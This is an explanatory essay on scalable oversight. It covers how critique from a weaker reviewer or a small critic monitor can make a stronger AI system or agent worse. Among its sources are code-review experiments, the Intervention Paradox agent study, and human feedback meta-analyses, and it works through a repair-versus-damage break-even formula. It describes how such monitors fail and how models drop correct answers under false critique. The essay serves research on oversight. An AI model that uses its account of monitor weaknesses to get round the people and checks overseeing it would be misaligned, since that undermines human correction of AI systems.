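# When critique from a less capable reviewer makes a stronger AI system worse

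## What it means for a weaker reviewer to critique a stronger AI system

People and AI models often review the work of an AI system that does the task better than they do. The reviewer says what is wrong with an answer or how to improve it, and the answer may then change, sometimes for the worse. In an experiment in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program that used a sorted list to find the median of a moving window of numbers, and it passed the hidden tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reviewed the program without running it and rebuilt it around a different data structure, and the new version failed. Across 116 programming problems, Claude Opus 4.7 alone passed 91.4% and GPT-5.5 alone passed 71.6%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, 82.8% passed, because the review fixed three failing programs but broke thirteen working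 ones.

The *stronger model* is the AI system whose answer is reviewed, and it does better at the task alone than its reviewer does. The *weaker reviewer* may be a person or another model. Strength is relative to the task, so GPT-5.5 counts as the weaker reviewer because it solves fewer of these problems, regardless of how it ranks on other tasks. A *critique* is a message that points out a fault in an answer or suggests an improvement, while a message with only "right" or "wrong" and no reason is a *bare verdict*.

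One reason people use a weaker reviewer to critique a stronger AI system is that they have no alternative. Developers train and check language models largely through human judgments of their output. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that this works only while the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. Models now write proofs, plans and code that their supervisors cannot fully verify. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems reliably *scalable oversight*, and they often study it by using a small model as the supervisor. Pan, Phang and colleagues did this in *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, where weaker models commented on stronger models' code, and the results varied across sets of tasks.

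The other reason is money. Tanveer (2026) notes in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* that using a flagship model at every stage of a pipeline is expensive, so developers give some stages to cheaper models. Checking is an obvious stage to hand off.

### Four arrangements

Reviewers enter the work at different points, and the way a review does harm depends on the point of entry.

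Jin and colleagues describe *comment-and-revise* in three steps. Given a question x, the stronger model S gives an answer a = S(x), the weaker model W writes a critique c = W(x, a), and S writes a revised answer r = S(x, a, c). A right answer is lost mostly when the critique is false and the stronger model accepts it. One of Tanveer's transcripts shows both. A model had correctly counted 17 circles in a geometry problem. The reviewer objected that some of the circles must coincide, citing a real theorem that did not support the objection, and the model changed its answer to 7. The reviewer in that run was a second copy of the same model, but a weaker reviewer could cause the same sequence. In the same run, the reviewer rejected 18 correct answers. The model kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong ones.

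In *review-and-rewrite*, the reviewer reads the stronger model's answer and writes the final version itself, as GPT-5.5 did with Claude's program. A single mistake by the reviewer can spoil the result, because no one with a better grasp of the task checks the rewrite. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested this arrangement on 48 pairs of open-weight models. Their prompt told the reviewer to keep a correct solution, but the reviewer still had to return a complete solution of its own. Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on coding tasks by 12 points. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the format itself makes damage more likely, because their reviewer always had to produce a final program and never had to decide first whether the draft needed any change.

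A reviewer can also give an agent a *warning in the middle of a task*, before there is a finished answer to review. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in a long series of actions. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic of 0.6 billion parameters to watch much larger agents. When the critic estimated the probability of failure at above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a message that failure was likely. Neither intervention included an explanation of what was wrong. The typical harm is that an intervention derails a run that would have succeeded. This happened even though the critic predicted failure well, separating failing from succeeding runs with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% success to below 39%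 on questions that require facts from several documents. Vasudev and colleagues attribute the difference between agents mainly to how each one responds to an interruption.

Finally, developers can use *critiques as training data*. Jin and colleagues collect a weaker model's comments on a stronger model's answers, keep those that pass a quality filter, and train the stronger model to answer without the comment as it would have answered with it. A bad critique that passes such a filter changes the model's parameters, so it can cause errors later on new questions, with no critique present to explain them.

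### Three baselines

Whether a critique made a system "worse" depends on what the system would have done without it. Experimenters compare the reviewed answer with three different baselines, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion.

The most direct way to measure the effect of review is to compare the revised answer with the stronger model's first answer. Zhang and Shrestha show how a different baseline misleads. When Qwen3-8B reviews the weaker Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics, accuracy rises 33.2 points over Llama alone but remains 6.4 points below Qwen3-8B alone. This problem does not arise when the weaker model is the reviewer, because the stronger model wrote the first answer. The net change in accuracy still combines two opposing effects, the share of wrong answers that review corrects (the *repair rate*) and the share of right answers it spoils (the *damage rate*).

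Comparing a revised answer with the first one doesn't show whether the critique caused the change, because a model that looks at its work again may make it better or worse with no critique at all. A *second pass without feedback* controls for this by having the model revise the same first answer after a neutral request. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) pairs every feedback message with one that says only to review the answer. Xiang and colleagues had a similar condition, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own programs. The pass rate stayed at 91.4%, with three programs fixed and three broken, so a second look did not by itself cause the loss when GPT-5.5 was the reviewer.

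An early experiment on summaries shows how much it can matter to include revision without feedback as a control. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) counts how often summaries revised with and without written feedback beat the originals. When the original ranked low among the summaries compared, the revision won 83% of the time with feedback and 49% without it. For higher-quality originals the order reversed, and revisions won about 8% of the time with feedback and about 31% without it. Both kinds of revision usually made a good summary worse, and feedback made that more likely.

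Jin and colleagues ran no such control, which leaves part of their result open. In one condition, they looked for a critique that had turned a right answer wrong. Where they found one, they gave it to the stronger model, Phi-4, with each of its sixteen first answers. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, at least one of the sixteen revisions was right on 88% of the tasks, compared with 78% for sixteen unrevised answers. The score was ten points higher even with critiques picked for the harm they had done, so much of the benefit on that test probably comes from the second pass.

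The third baseline is *an equal number of independent attempts*. A review takes at least one extra model call, which could instead produce a fresh answer. *Self-Refine* (2023), which describes a method for having a model criticise and improve its own output, tested whether refinement does anything that generating more outputs would not, by comparing refined answers with four fresh ones. Extra attempts can have a large effect. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 4,181 competition mathematics problems to one model in several arrangements. A single attempt solved 56.8% of them. The same model with repeated attempts, a memory of its failures and no reviewer solved 78.8%, and a pipeline with a planner and a reviewer solved 85.2%. The arrangement without a reviewer thus achieved 22 of the 28 points that the pipeline gained over a single attempt.

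Jin and colleagues compare one reviewed answer with one fresh answer, but the reviewed answer takes two calls to the stronger model, one to write and one to revise, while the fresh answer takes only one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reviewed answer was right 52.0% of the time and a single fresh answer 50.5%. Two fresh answers included a right one 62.1% of the time. On IFEval the reviewed answer stayed ahead, at 72.1% against 68.0% for two fresh ones. Counting a pair as right when either answer is right favors the fresh answers, because somebody still has to pick the right one. Zhang and Shrestha therefore built a simple selector. It took one independent answer from each model and chose between them using figures such as answer length and the probabilities the models gave to their own words. It was 2.7 points more accurate on average than having the weaker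 model review the stronger.

When several models take part, a majority vote can play the same role. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the models' majority vote before they had seen one another's reasoning with their vote after two rounds of debate. With two copies of Llama-3.1-8B and one of the weaker Mistral-7B, the vote was right on 51.8% of the general-knowledge questions before the debate and 43.6% after it.

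### The argument for weak critique

Despite such losses, there is a serious argument that critique from a weaker reviewer should be safe. It has three premises:

1. A weaker reviewer can find real faults in work that it could not have produced.
2. The stronger model can turn a true remark into a better answer.
3. The stronger model can recognise a false remark and set it aside.

Therefore weak critique helps, or at worst does nothing.

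Premise 1 rests on the common view that checking is easier than doing. A reader who could not write a proof may still notice that it never treats the case of zero. Jin and colleagues give similar examples, such as a missing condition or an untested boundary case, and some measurements support the view. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo answers only 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet the far stronger GPT-5.4 agrees with its verdict in 95.3% of its critiques. Agreement on a verdict is a modest standard, since a reviewer can be right that an answer fails and wrong about why. Other results count against the view. On one task in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 reached 82.8% with feedback based on whether its answers were correct, and 74.5% with feedback from the weaker GPT-5 mini. Critics can also reject good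 work. In tests of *ProofCouncil* (2026), an AI system for open mathematical problems, the system's critic rejected one solution at every stage, but human referees later judged the output correct up to minor revisions.

Premise 2 relies on a division of labour in which the reviewer points out problems and the stronger model, which knows more, fixes them. This requires the model to act on the criticism as well as understand it, and Yang and colleagues found that a solver can receive a correct warning and still keep the same answer.

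The promise of safety depends on premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 give a reason to expect some benefit, but they don't address what happens when the reviewer is mistaken, as a reviewer that is worse at the task sometimes will be. Jin and colleagues make a narrower claim that doesn't need premise 3, because they require only that a critique be "non-misleading". Many critiques are also only partly correct. For instance, a critique may identify a real fault but propose the wrong fix, and the model must then accept the diagnosis while rejecting the fix.

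The argument describes comment-and-revise, where the stronger model decides the final answer, and it fits other arrangements less well. In review-and-rewrite, premise 3 doesn't apply because the stronger model never sees the remark. Much the same is true for an agent whose last action the system has just undone. In training, a filter sorts the critiques before the model learns from them, so safety depends on the filter.

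Experiments can test each premise separately. For premise 1, researchers compare a reviewer's critiques with known faults. For premise 2, they give the stronger model critiques they know to be true and count the answers that improve. For premise 3, they criticize answers they know to be right and count how many the model abandons.

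## When feedback helps or harms people

Psychologists have studied feedback between people for more than a century, but they have learned far more about what recipients do with it than about how skilled its source has to be. In their research, *feedback* means any information about how well a person did a task, including grades, praise and verdicts without explanation, as well as critiques that explain what went wrong.

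For much of that century, most psychologists believed that feedback nearly always improves performance. *Feedback Interventions* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1998) traces this belief mainly to two people. The first, Edward Thorndike, treated positive feedback as a reward and negative feedback as a punishment. In his theory, rewards strengthen the right behaviour and punishments weaken the wrong one, so both should help. Yet he noticed that school grades can impede learning, and he suspected this was because they compare pupils with one another and contain little detail about the work. His theory did not explain why a comparison with other pupils should matter.

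The other was R. B. Ammons, who reviewed fifty years of research in 1956 and concluded that knowing the results of their work increases both people's learning and their motivation. Ammons left out findings that didn't fit. For example, S. L. Pressey had built a mechanical device that showed students immediately whether each answer on a multiple-choice test was correct. Pressey reported that the device usually improved learning but sometimes reduced it, as with Russian vocabulary, and Ammons mentioned only the improvement. Ammons also took people's liking for feedback as a sign that it helps them, although wanting to hear about one's performance is different from wanting to improve it.

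### How often feedback lowers performance

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, tested the belief quantitatively. They started with about 3,000 papers and technical reports and discarded studies that had no adequate control group, mixed feedback with some other treatment, had fewer than ten participants, did not measure performance, or gave too little detail to calculate an effect. That left 131 studies of about 12,000 people, with 23,663 observations and 607 comparisons of performance with and without feedback.

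The studies used very different tasks, so Kluger and DeNisi expressed each result on a common scale, Cohen's *d*:

d = (mean score with feedback − mean score without feedback) / standard deviation of the scores

A *d* of 0 means feedback made no difference, and a negative *d* means people did worse with it. The mean across all comparisons was 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 66% of people who received none.

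More than a third of the comparisons were negative. A small study can show a negative effect by chance even when feedback helps, but Kluger and DeNisi calculated that chance could not account for so many. The results must have varied widely around their mean of 0.41. If they followed a bell curve, a third would fall below zero only if the standard deviation was about 0.95, more than twice the average benefit.

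On average, telling people that they had failed affected their later performance about as much, and in the same direction, as telling them that they had succeeded. The data therefore did not support the obvious explanation that praise helps people and criticism hurts them.

### Where feedback directs attention

Kluger and DeNisi proposed *feedback intervention theory* to explain the harm. The theory has three steps:

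1. People compare feedback with a goal or standard. When they notice a gap, they try to close it.
2. People have many goals at once but limited attention, so only the gaps they attend to affect what they do.
3. Feedback changes what people attend to, and therefore which gap they try to close.

A person's attention can go to three levels. At the lowest, they think about how to do the task. At the middle level, they think about their motivation for the task, such as whether to try harder or keep going. At the highest, they think about themselves, such as whether they are any good or how they look to others. Kluger and DeNisi predicted that feedback would work less well the closer it brought attention to the self.

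If a student learns that the second paragraph of her essay contradicts the first, she will probably reread both. If she learns instead that her essay came near the bottom of the class, she may start thinking about her own ability, which harms the essay. Worry takes up mental capacity she needs for writing and stirs up emotions that interfere with it. She can also, without improving the essay, close the gap between how well she did and how well she wanted to do, for instance by deciding that the course doesn't matter to her. The first message is *task-directed feedback*, which draws attention to the work, and the second is *self-directed feedback*, which draws attention to the worth or ability of the person who did it.

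Task difficulty matters too. Kluger and DeNisi report that feedback had better effects on simple or familiar tasks, so the people who most need feedback tend to gain the least from it. On an easy task, a person has capacity to spare, and attention to the self may even help, just as an audience can help a performer who has mastered the material.

A single intervention can also help one part of a task while hindering another. B. Kairi tested the effect of an observer, rather than feedback, on participants who picked out which of three lights was farthest from the other two. When an experimenter sat beside them, they moved their hands to the light faster but took slightly longer to start moving, although the delay was not statistically reliable. If feedback has similarly mixed effects, a total score could hide them.

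To test the theory, Kluger and DeNisi sorted the comparisons by features of the feedback and computed the mean effect with and without each feature.

| Feature of the feedback | Mean *d* with the feature | Mean *d* without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Reports the change since the last attempt | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Discourages the recipient | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Contains praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
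| Poses a high threat to self-esteem (against a low threat) | 0.08 | 0.47 |

The results mostly fit the theory. Feedback worked better when it contained the correct solution or showed people how their performance had changed, both of which direct attention to the task. A high threat to self-esteem removed most of the benefit. Discouraging feedback was the only kind in the table that lowered performance on average. This is compatible with the finding that good and bad news have similar effects, because bad news need not be discouraging. For example, "Four of your ten answers are wrong" reports a failure without suggesting that the person should give up.

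The most telling result is that feedback containing praise had almost no effect. Praise is pleasant and unthreatening, so a theory based on rewards would predict that it helps. Kluger and DeNisi suggest that praise, like destructive criticism, makes people think about themselves.

These figures are weaker evidence than an experiment on each feature would be, because each row compares two groups of studies that may also differ in other ways. The features also tend to occur together. A study with threatening feedback might also have used a harder task or left out the correct solution, so the differences in the table can't be added up to predict the effect of a particular message. Even together, the features leave much of the variation unexplained, and Kluger and DeNisi describe the role of the task in particular as poorly understood.

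### Levels of feedback and the role of goals

Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, drew a finer distinction between kinds of feedback, based on research in education. They too concluded that feedback has a large influence on learning, which can be positive or negative. They distinguish four levels, and a student who has solved an equation incorrectly could receive feedback at any of them:

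- **Task:** whether the work is right, such as "x should be 4."
- **Process:** the method behind the work, such as "You need to multiply out the brackets before you subtract."
- **Self-regulation:** how the student monitors the work, such as "Put your answer back into the equation to see whether it holds."
- **Self:** the student as a person, such as "You're good at maths."

Feedback on self-regulation and feedback about the self are easy to confuse because their names are similar. Feedback on self-regulation concerns something the student does, and it usually leads back to the task. Feedback about the self is usually praise, contains almost no information about the work, and was the least effective of the four types. A critique that explains an error normally works at the level of task or process. A verdict with no explanation gives very little information, all of it at the task level.

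Feedback also needs a standard to compare the work with. In 2002, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed much of the research on goals, reviewed meta-analyses that compared specific, difficult goals with the instruction to "do your best". People with specific, difficult goals did better by an average of 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, depending on the meta-analysis. A specific target, such as forty correct answers, keeps people from counting many different results as good enough, as they can when they are only trying to do their best.

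This fits feedback intervention theory, because a specific goal lets the recipient think about how their work on the task falls short of it. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback worked better when combined with goal-setting, and they advise managers and teachers not to give one without the other. They also warn that without a clear goal, the recipient may pursue an aim the reviewer didn't intend. Someone who hears only that a report is "too long" might remove the evidence when the reviewer wanted a shorter introduction.

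### Later meta-analyses

A much larger review of feedback in education gives a more favourable picture. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 994 effects from 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants. The mean effect was 0.55 standard deviations, or 0.48 after they removed 35 extreme values. Several of the removed values came from an earlier review of music as a reward for learning, which listed one implausible effect of almost 12 standard deviations. Of the 994 effects, 17% were negative, about half the share Kluger and DeNisi found.

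Part of the difference probably comes from how researchers ran and published the studies. About a quarter of the effects came from studies with no control group, which compared the same students before and after feedback. Students usually improve with teaching and practice anyway, so these studies count that improvement as an effect of feedback. Tests of critique on an AI system's answer have the same problem if they don't include a second pass without the critique as a control. The studies without a control group had a mean effect of 0.63, while those with one had a mean of 0.42, nearly identical to the 0.41 from 1996.

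The mean effect was also higher in journal articles (0.49) than in dissertations (0.36), and Wisniewski and colleagues suspect that low or negative results are less likely to be published in journals. The true share of negative effects may therefore be higher than 17%, even in schools and universities.

Feedback that contained more information had much larger effects. Rewards and punishments, which contain almost none, had a mean effect of 0.24. The mean was 0.46 for feedback that marked answers right or wrong and supplied the correct ones, and 0.99 for feedback that also helped students monitor how they worked. The last figure rests on only 42 effects, and other differences between the studies may account for some of it. Still, the order agrees with Kluger and DeNisi's finding that including the correct solution helps.

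Most of the negative effects on motivation also came from uninformative feedback. Of the results for outcomes such as persistence and confidence, 21% were negative, and 86% of the interventions behind those negative results were rewards or punishments with little information. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that uninformative feedback, rather than feedback in general, damages motivation.

Half of the effects in that review date from 1985 or earlier, before computers commonly gave feedback. Reviews of automated feedback also find large variation. A 2023 meta-analysis, *Automated feedback and writing*, covers 84 effects from 20 studies of software that comments on students' texts. The mean effect was 0.55 standard deviations, but only 70% of the effects were positive, and they ranged from −1.73 to 2.99. Some of the negative effects are surely chance results from small groups, but they are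 still common, even though students have less reason to fear criticism from a program than from a teacher.

*Effects of AI-based real-time feedback on students' motor-skill performance in physical education* reports a mean effect of 1.48 across 11 studies, which is a very large benefit. The 95% confidence interval for that mean is 0.74 to 2.23, but the true effect in a new, similar study could plausibly fall anywhere from −1.04 to 4.00. A teacher who introduces such a system could therefore see it do harm even if the estimated average is correct.

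### When weaker writers review stronger ones

Few of the studies in these reviews recorded whether the person giving feedback was better or worse at the task than the person receiving it. In the education review, feedback from one student to another had a mean effect of 0.85, the highest for any direction of feedback, but that mean is based on only eight studies. The best evidence on reviewers' skill comes from university courses in which students comment on each other's essays.

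Students often doubt that a weaker writer can help them. Patchan and Schunn (2016), in *Understanding the Effects of Receiving Peer Feedback for Text Revision*, quote one who thought that a reviewer who wrote less well than they did could not help them advance. To test this, they studied 189 students in a large psychology course at an American university. Each student wrote a three-page paper on whether a news site had reported a psychological study accurately. Patchan and Schunn used verbal test scores and grades in composition courses to divide the students at the median into stronger and weaker writers. They randomly assigned each student to receive comments from either four weaker writers or four stronger ones. Writers and reviewers were anonymous, and neither knew the other's level.

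Two writing experts checked every criticism against the revised paper. They recorded whether the writer had acted on it and, if so, whether the paper had improved. The results below are for criticisms of larger matters such as clarity, argument and missing content.

| Writer | Reviewers | Criticisms the writer acted on | Resulting revisions that improved the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Weaker | 29% | 22% |
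| Stronger | Stronger | 33% | 29% |
| Weaker | Weaker | 38% | 30% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 27% | 20% |

For stronger writers, neither difference between weaker and stronger reviewers was statistically significant, and Patchan and Schunn conclude that these writers benefited equally from both. Weaker reviewers may still have helped them somewhat less. Multiplying the two shares shows that about 6 in every 100 criticisms from weaker reviewers led to an improvement in a stronger writer's paper, compared with nearly 10 in every 100 from stronger reviewers.

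In one experiment, weaker writers did significantly better with comments from other weaker writers. *The effects of skill diversity on commenting and revisions* (Patchan, Hawk and colleagues, 2012) reported an earlier experiment that compared the students with the highest and lowest verbal scores in a cognitive science course. There, the weaker writers acted on more of the comments from stronger reviewers, while the stronger writers received similar kinds of comments from both groups. The results for weaker writers conflict, but neither experiment found that stronger writers lose much when their reviewers are weak.

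The 2016 experiment provides little evidence that weak reviewers damaged good papers. Revisions that made a paper worse were so rare that the experts counted them together with revisions that made no difference. The published figures therefore don't give a separate rate for harmful revisions, but it must have been low.

One reason may be that writers ignored most of the criticism they received. Stronger writers ignored 71% of the criticisms from weaker reviewers and 67% of those from stronger reviewers, so they can't have been very sensitive to who was advising them. The argument for weak critique relies on the more capable party ignoring false criticisms. The experts did not record which criticisms were true, so the writers may have rejected the bad advice, or they may have skipped whatever would have taken the most work.

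There are other reasons not to expect feedback to be as safe elsewhere. A poor suggestion usually does little harm to an essay, whereas one mistaken change can make a correct calculation wrong. The stronger and weaker writers also differed less in their drafts than in their test scores. Experts gave the stronger writers' first drafts an average of 17.0 points out of 40 and the weaker writers' drafts 14.8, so even the stronger writers had plenty to improve. Finally, every student received comments, so the experiment had no control group that revised without feedback.

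Stronger reviewers pointed out more large problems in the weaker papers than in the stronger ones, averaging 10.7 and 8.5 per paper. Weaker reviewers averaged 7.3 in the weaker papers and 8.0 in the stronger ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Patchan and Schunn (2015) found the same pattern in a study of how students review, and also that weaker reviewers gave more praise and less criticism overall. The number of objections a weak reviewer raises may therefore be almost useless for judging the quality of the work. That does no harm if the author judges each objection on its merits, but it will mislead an author who takes a long list of problems as evidence of a bad draft.

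Several weak reviewers together may do better than one expert. *You Write Better When You Get Feedback From Multiple Peers Than an Expert* (Cho and Schunn, 2004) reports an experiment with 28 students, who were matched by writing skill and randomly assigned to receive comments from one expert, one fellow student, or six fellow students. The expert had a doctorate in the subject and had taught similar courses for eight years. The students did not know who had reviewed their papers, and the expert later rated all the papers without knowing which group they came from. Papers with six student reviewers improved significantly more than papers with the expert's comments, and no other difference between groups was significant.

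The groups had only nine or ten students each, and the experiment varied the number of reviewers along with their expertise. Six reviewers write more comments than one and catch different problems, and the writer has better grounds for believing a point that several of them raise. Any of these differences could explain the result. The experiment does not show that a single student gives better advice than an expert, since students with one student reviewer did not do significantly better than those with the expert.

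*Student revision with peer and expert reviewing* (Cho and MacArthur, 2010) also compared one expert, one student and several students as reviewers, again with 28 writers. Writers with several student reviewers received the most feedback and made the most complex revisions. Complex revisions were more common after nondirective comments, which do not prescribe a particular change, and were associated with better papers. Nondirective comments may therefore help when a weak reviewer notices a real problem but would choose a poor remedy, because the more skilled author can supply a better one. The finding is a correlation, though, and better writers might have been more willing to attempt complex changes.

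### What the theory assumes about people

Feedback intervention theory uses two facts about people to explain why feedback can harm their work. People have limited attention, so worrying about themselves leaves less for the task. They also want to protect their self-image, and a threat to it provokes emotions and efforts to feel better that do not help the work. Both facts are needed to explain why feedback that threatens self-esteem is much less useful than feedback that does not. Without a self-image to protect, people would have nothing to worry about, and the worry would not hurt their work if their attention were unlimited.

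The benefit of information depends much less on these facts. A message that contains the correct solution can help any recipient able to understand and use it. The evidence on informative feedback is therefore a better guide to other kinds of recipient than the evidence on praise and threat.

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the human findings to AI systems, using them as a standard for the feedback that people give to chat assistants. Such feedback is rare and often as vague as "wrong". The paper cites a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained any feedback. It justifies the comparison by arguing that people talk to these systems much as they talk to each other. This suggests that people may have similar habits when they give feedback to a model, but it isn't evidence of how the model responds. No one has shown that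 a model has a self-image to protect in the sense the theory requires, but it learned from text by people who have one, and it could have picked up their reactions to blame and praise without the causes behind them.

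## When a critique breaks more than it repairs

GPT-5.5's review of Claude Opus 4.7's programs repaired three of the ten that failed (30%) and broke 13 of the 106 that worked (12%). The pass rate fell even though the repair rate was higher than the damage rate, because Claude had far more working programs than failing ones.

### The net effect of review

Let p be the share of answers that are wrong before review, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. Review changes a share p·r of all answers from wrong to right and a share (1 − p)·d from right to wrong, so

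change in accuracy = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Accuracy rises when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides turns this into p·(r + d) > d. Review therefore helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side is the share of answers that must be wrong beforehand for review to break even. With r = 0.30 and d = 0.12, it is 0.12 / 0.42, or 29%. At these rates, a model that gets half its answers wrong would gain 9 percentage points of accuracy from review (0.50 × 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.09), while a model that gets 5% wrong would lose about 10 (0.05 × 0.30 − 0.95 × 0.12 = −0.099).

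The requirement becomes much harder to meet as accuracy approaches 100%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate when a model starts at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times when it starts at 95%. At 95%, a reviewer that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. Reitich applies the same reasoning to an older test in which GPT-4 reconsidered its answers to 200 school mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so repairs could have offset at most nine losses.

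Two real models can repair the same share of their wrong answers, yet one can gain accuracy while the other loses it. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 models revise their own answers without any critique. Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no reading questions each repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers and the larger one only 5.4%. Because the smaller model started at 17% accuracy and the larger one at 89%, the smaller still gained 25.5 points while the larger lost 1.1. The 17% is surprisingly low for that model, and the scoring script may have marked some right answers wrong because it failed to read them, a risk Zhang acknowledges, but the net change is calculated the same way regardless.

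These comparisons treat r and d as independent of p, but a stronger model's errors may be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), DeepSeek-Chat was 94% accurate and corrected 5 of its 30 errors when asked to check its work, while GPT-3.5 was 66% accurate and corrected 45 of 168. Li suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper, such as misreading the problem, while a weak model makes more arithmetic slips. Five corrections are too few to establish that stronger models' errors are harder to correct. If they are, the threshold rises as a model improves, while the share of wrong answers falls.

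Damage rates can also depend on which model is helping which. Reitich gave one model another's worked solution and asked it to solve the problem again. Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems alone, but 67.4% after seeing solutions from the weaker Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 errors but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a model would have gained only if it had failed more than 41% of the problems alone. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions, its score rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, with 263 errors corrected and ten right answers lost. The models saw worked solutions rather than critiques, but the formula applies to anything that changes an answer.

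### The Intervention Paradox

Vasudev and colleagues used the formula to explain how their 0.6-billion-parameter critic affected agents running on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They trained the critic on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled by whether its run eventually succeeded.

The critic's score of 0.94 for predicting failure on tasks it had not seen in training is an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen step from a failing run gets a higher failure score than one from a successful run. AUROC depends only on how the critic ranks the steps, so it doesn't measure how many successful runs score high enough to trigger an intervention, or what an intervention does to them.

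A failure predictor can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks rather than detecting that a run has gone wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Vasudev and colleagues pooled steps from two sets of tasks with different failure rates, so part of their 0.94 AUROC may reflect task difficulty.

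Vasudev and colleagues tried both interventions, rolling back the last action and appending a warning. They tested each with the critic's raw scores and with *calibrated* scores, which they adjusted to match the observed failure rates more closely. An agent could take up to 15 actions and receive up to three interventions per task.

The experiments tested all four settings on three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA has tasks for a general assistant that can use the web and other tools, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text. The critic's training data included no runs from ALFWorld.

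| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Best of four settings | Worst of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
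| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No setting raised success on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even in its best setting, so the interventions must have spoiled at least 40% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. GAIA has only 30 tasks, and Vasudev and colleagues estimate that it can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. MiniMax's losses there are clear, but the other two agents' losses could be due to chance.

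The only notable gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where the model almost always fails. The evidence for this gain is weak because it is the best of four settings, and its p-value of 0.014 would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold after correcting for all four tests.

### A worked example

Before the full ALFWorld test, Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot with Qwen on 50 tasks. Qwen failed 89% of the time without the critic. The interventions had a repair rate of about 0.12 and a damage rate of about 0.56, so the threshold was

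0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82

Qwen's failure rate was above 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

Review helped even though it spoiled more than half of the successes, because there were so few of them. As an illustration, suppose that the same rates applied to an agent that fails 40% of the time:

0.40 × 0.12 − 0.60 × 0.56 = 0.048 − 0.336 = −0.288

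That agent would lose about 29 points. Nobody has measured this case, and a real agent with fewer failures would have its own values of r and d.

The measured gain in the pilot was 4.7 points, but its close match with the formula isn't evidence for the formula, which is true by definition when all the numbers come from the same runs. The useful test is whether a pilot's rates predict later results. In the full evaluation, Qwen failed 94% of the time, so the pilot's rates predicted a gain of about 8 points. The actual gain was between 1.1 and 2.8 points, depending on the setting. The pilot's rates correctly predicted that intervention would help but greatly overestimated how much. When about one task in ten succeeds, 50 tasks include only about five successes, so a damage rate estimated from them is very uncertain.

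### How the interventions did harm

Almost all the harm on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, and Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo". The critic intervened three times, and Qwen then returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling. In another run, Qwen guessed wrong about which of two singers had released more solo albums, but after three interventions it looked up the answer and got it right. In both runs, the interventions pushed Qwen away from its quick first answer, which helps only when that answer is wrong.

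Interventions also tended to lead to more interventions. When an agent abandoned its answer to search for evidence, the search could trigger another warning, and some agents ran out of steps. MiniMax gave no answer on 46.1% of HotPotQA questions with the critic, compared with 3.3% without it. Much of its drop in performance therefore came from failing to finish, a risk for agents with a limited number of steps but not for a model that revises a single answer.

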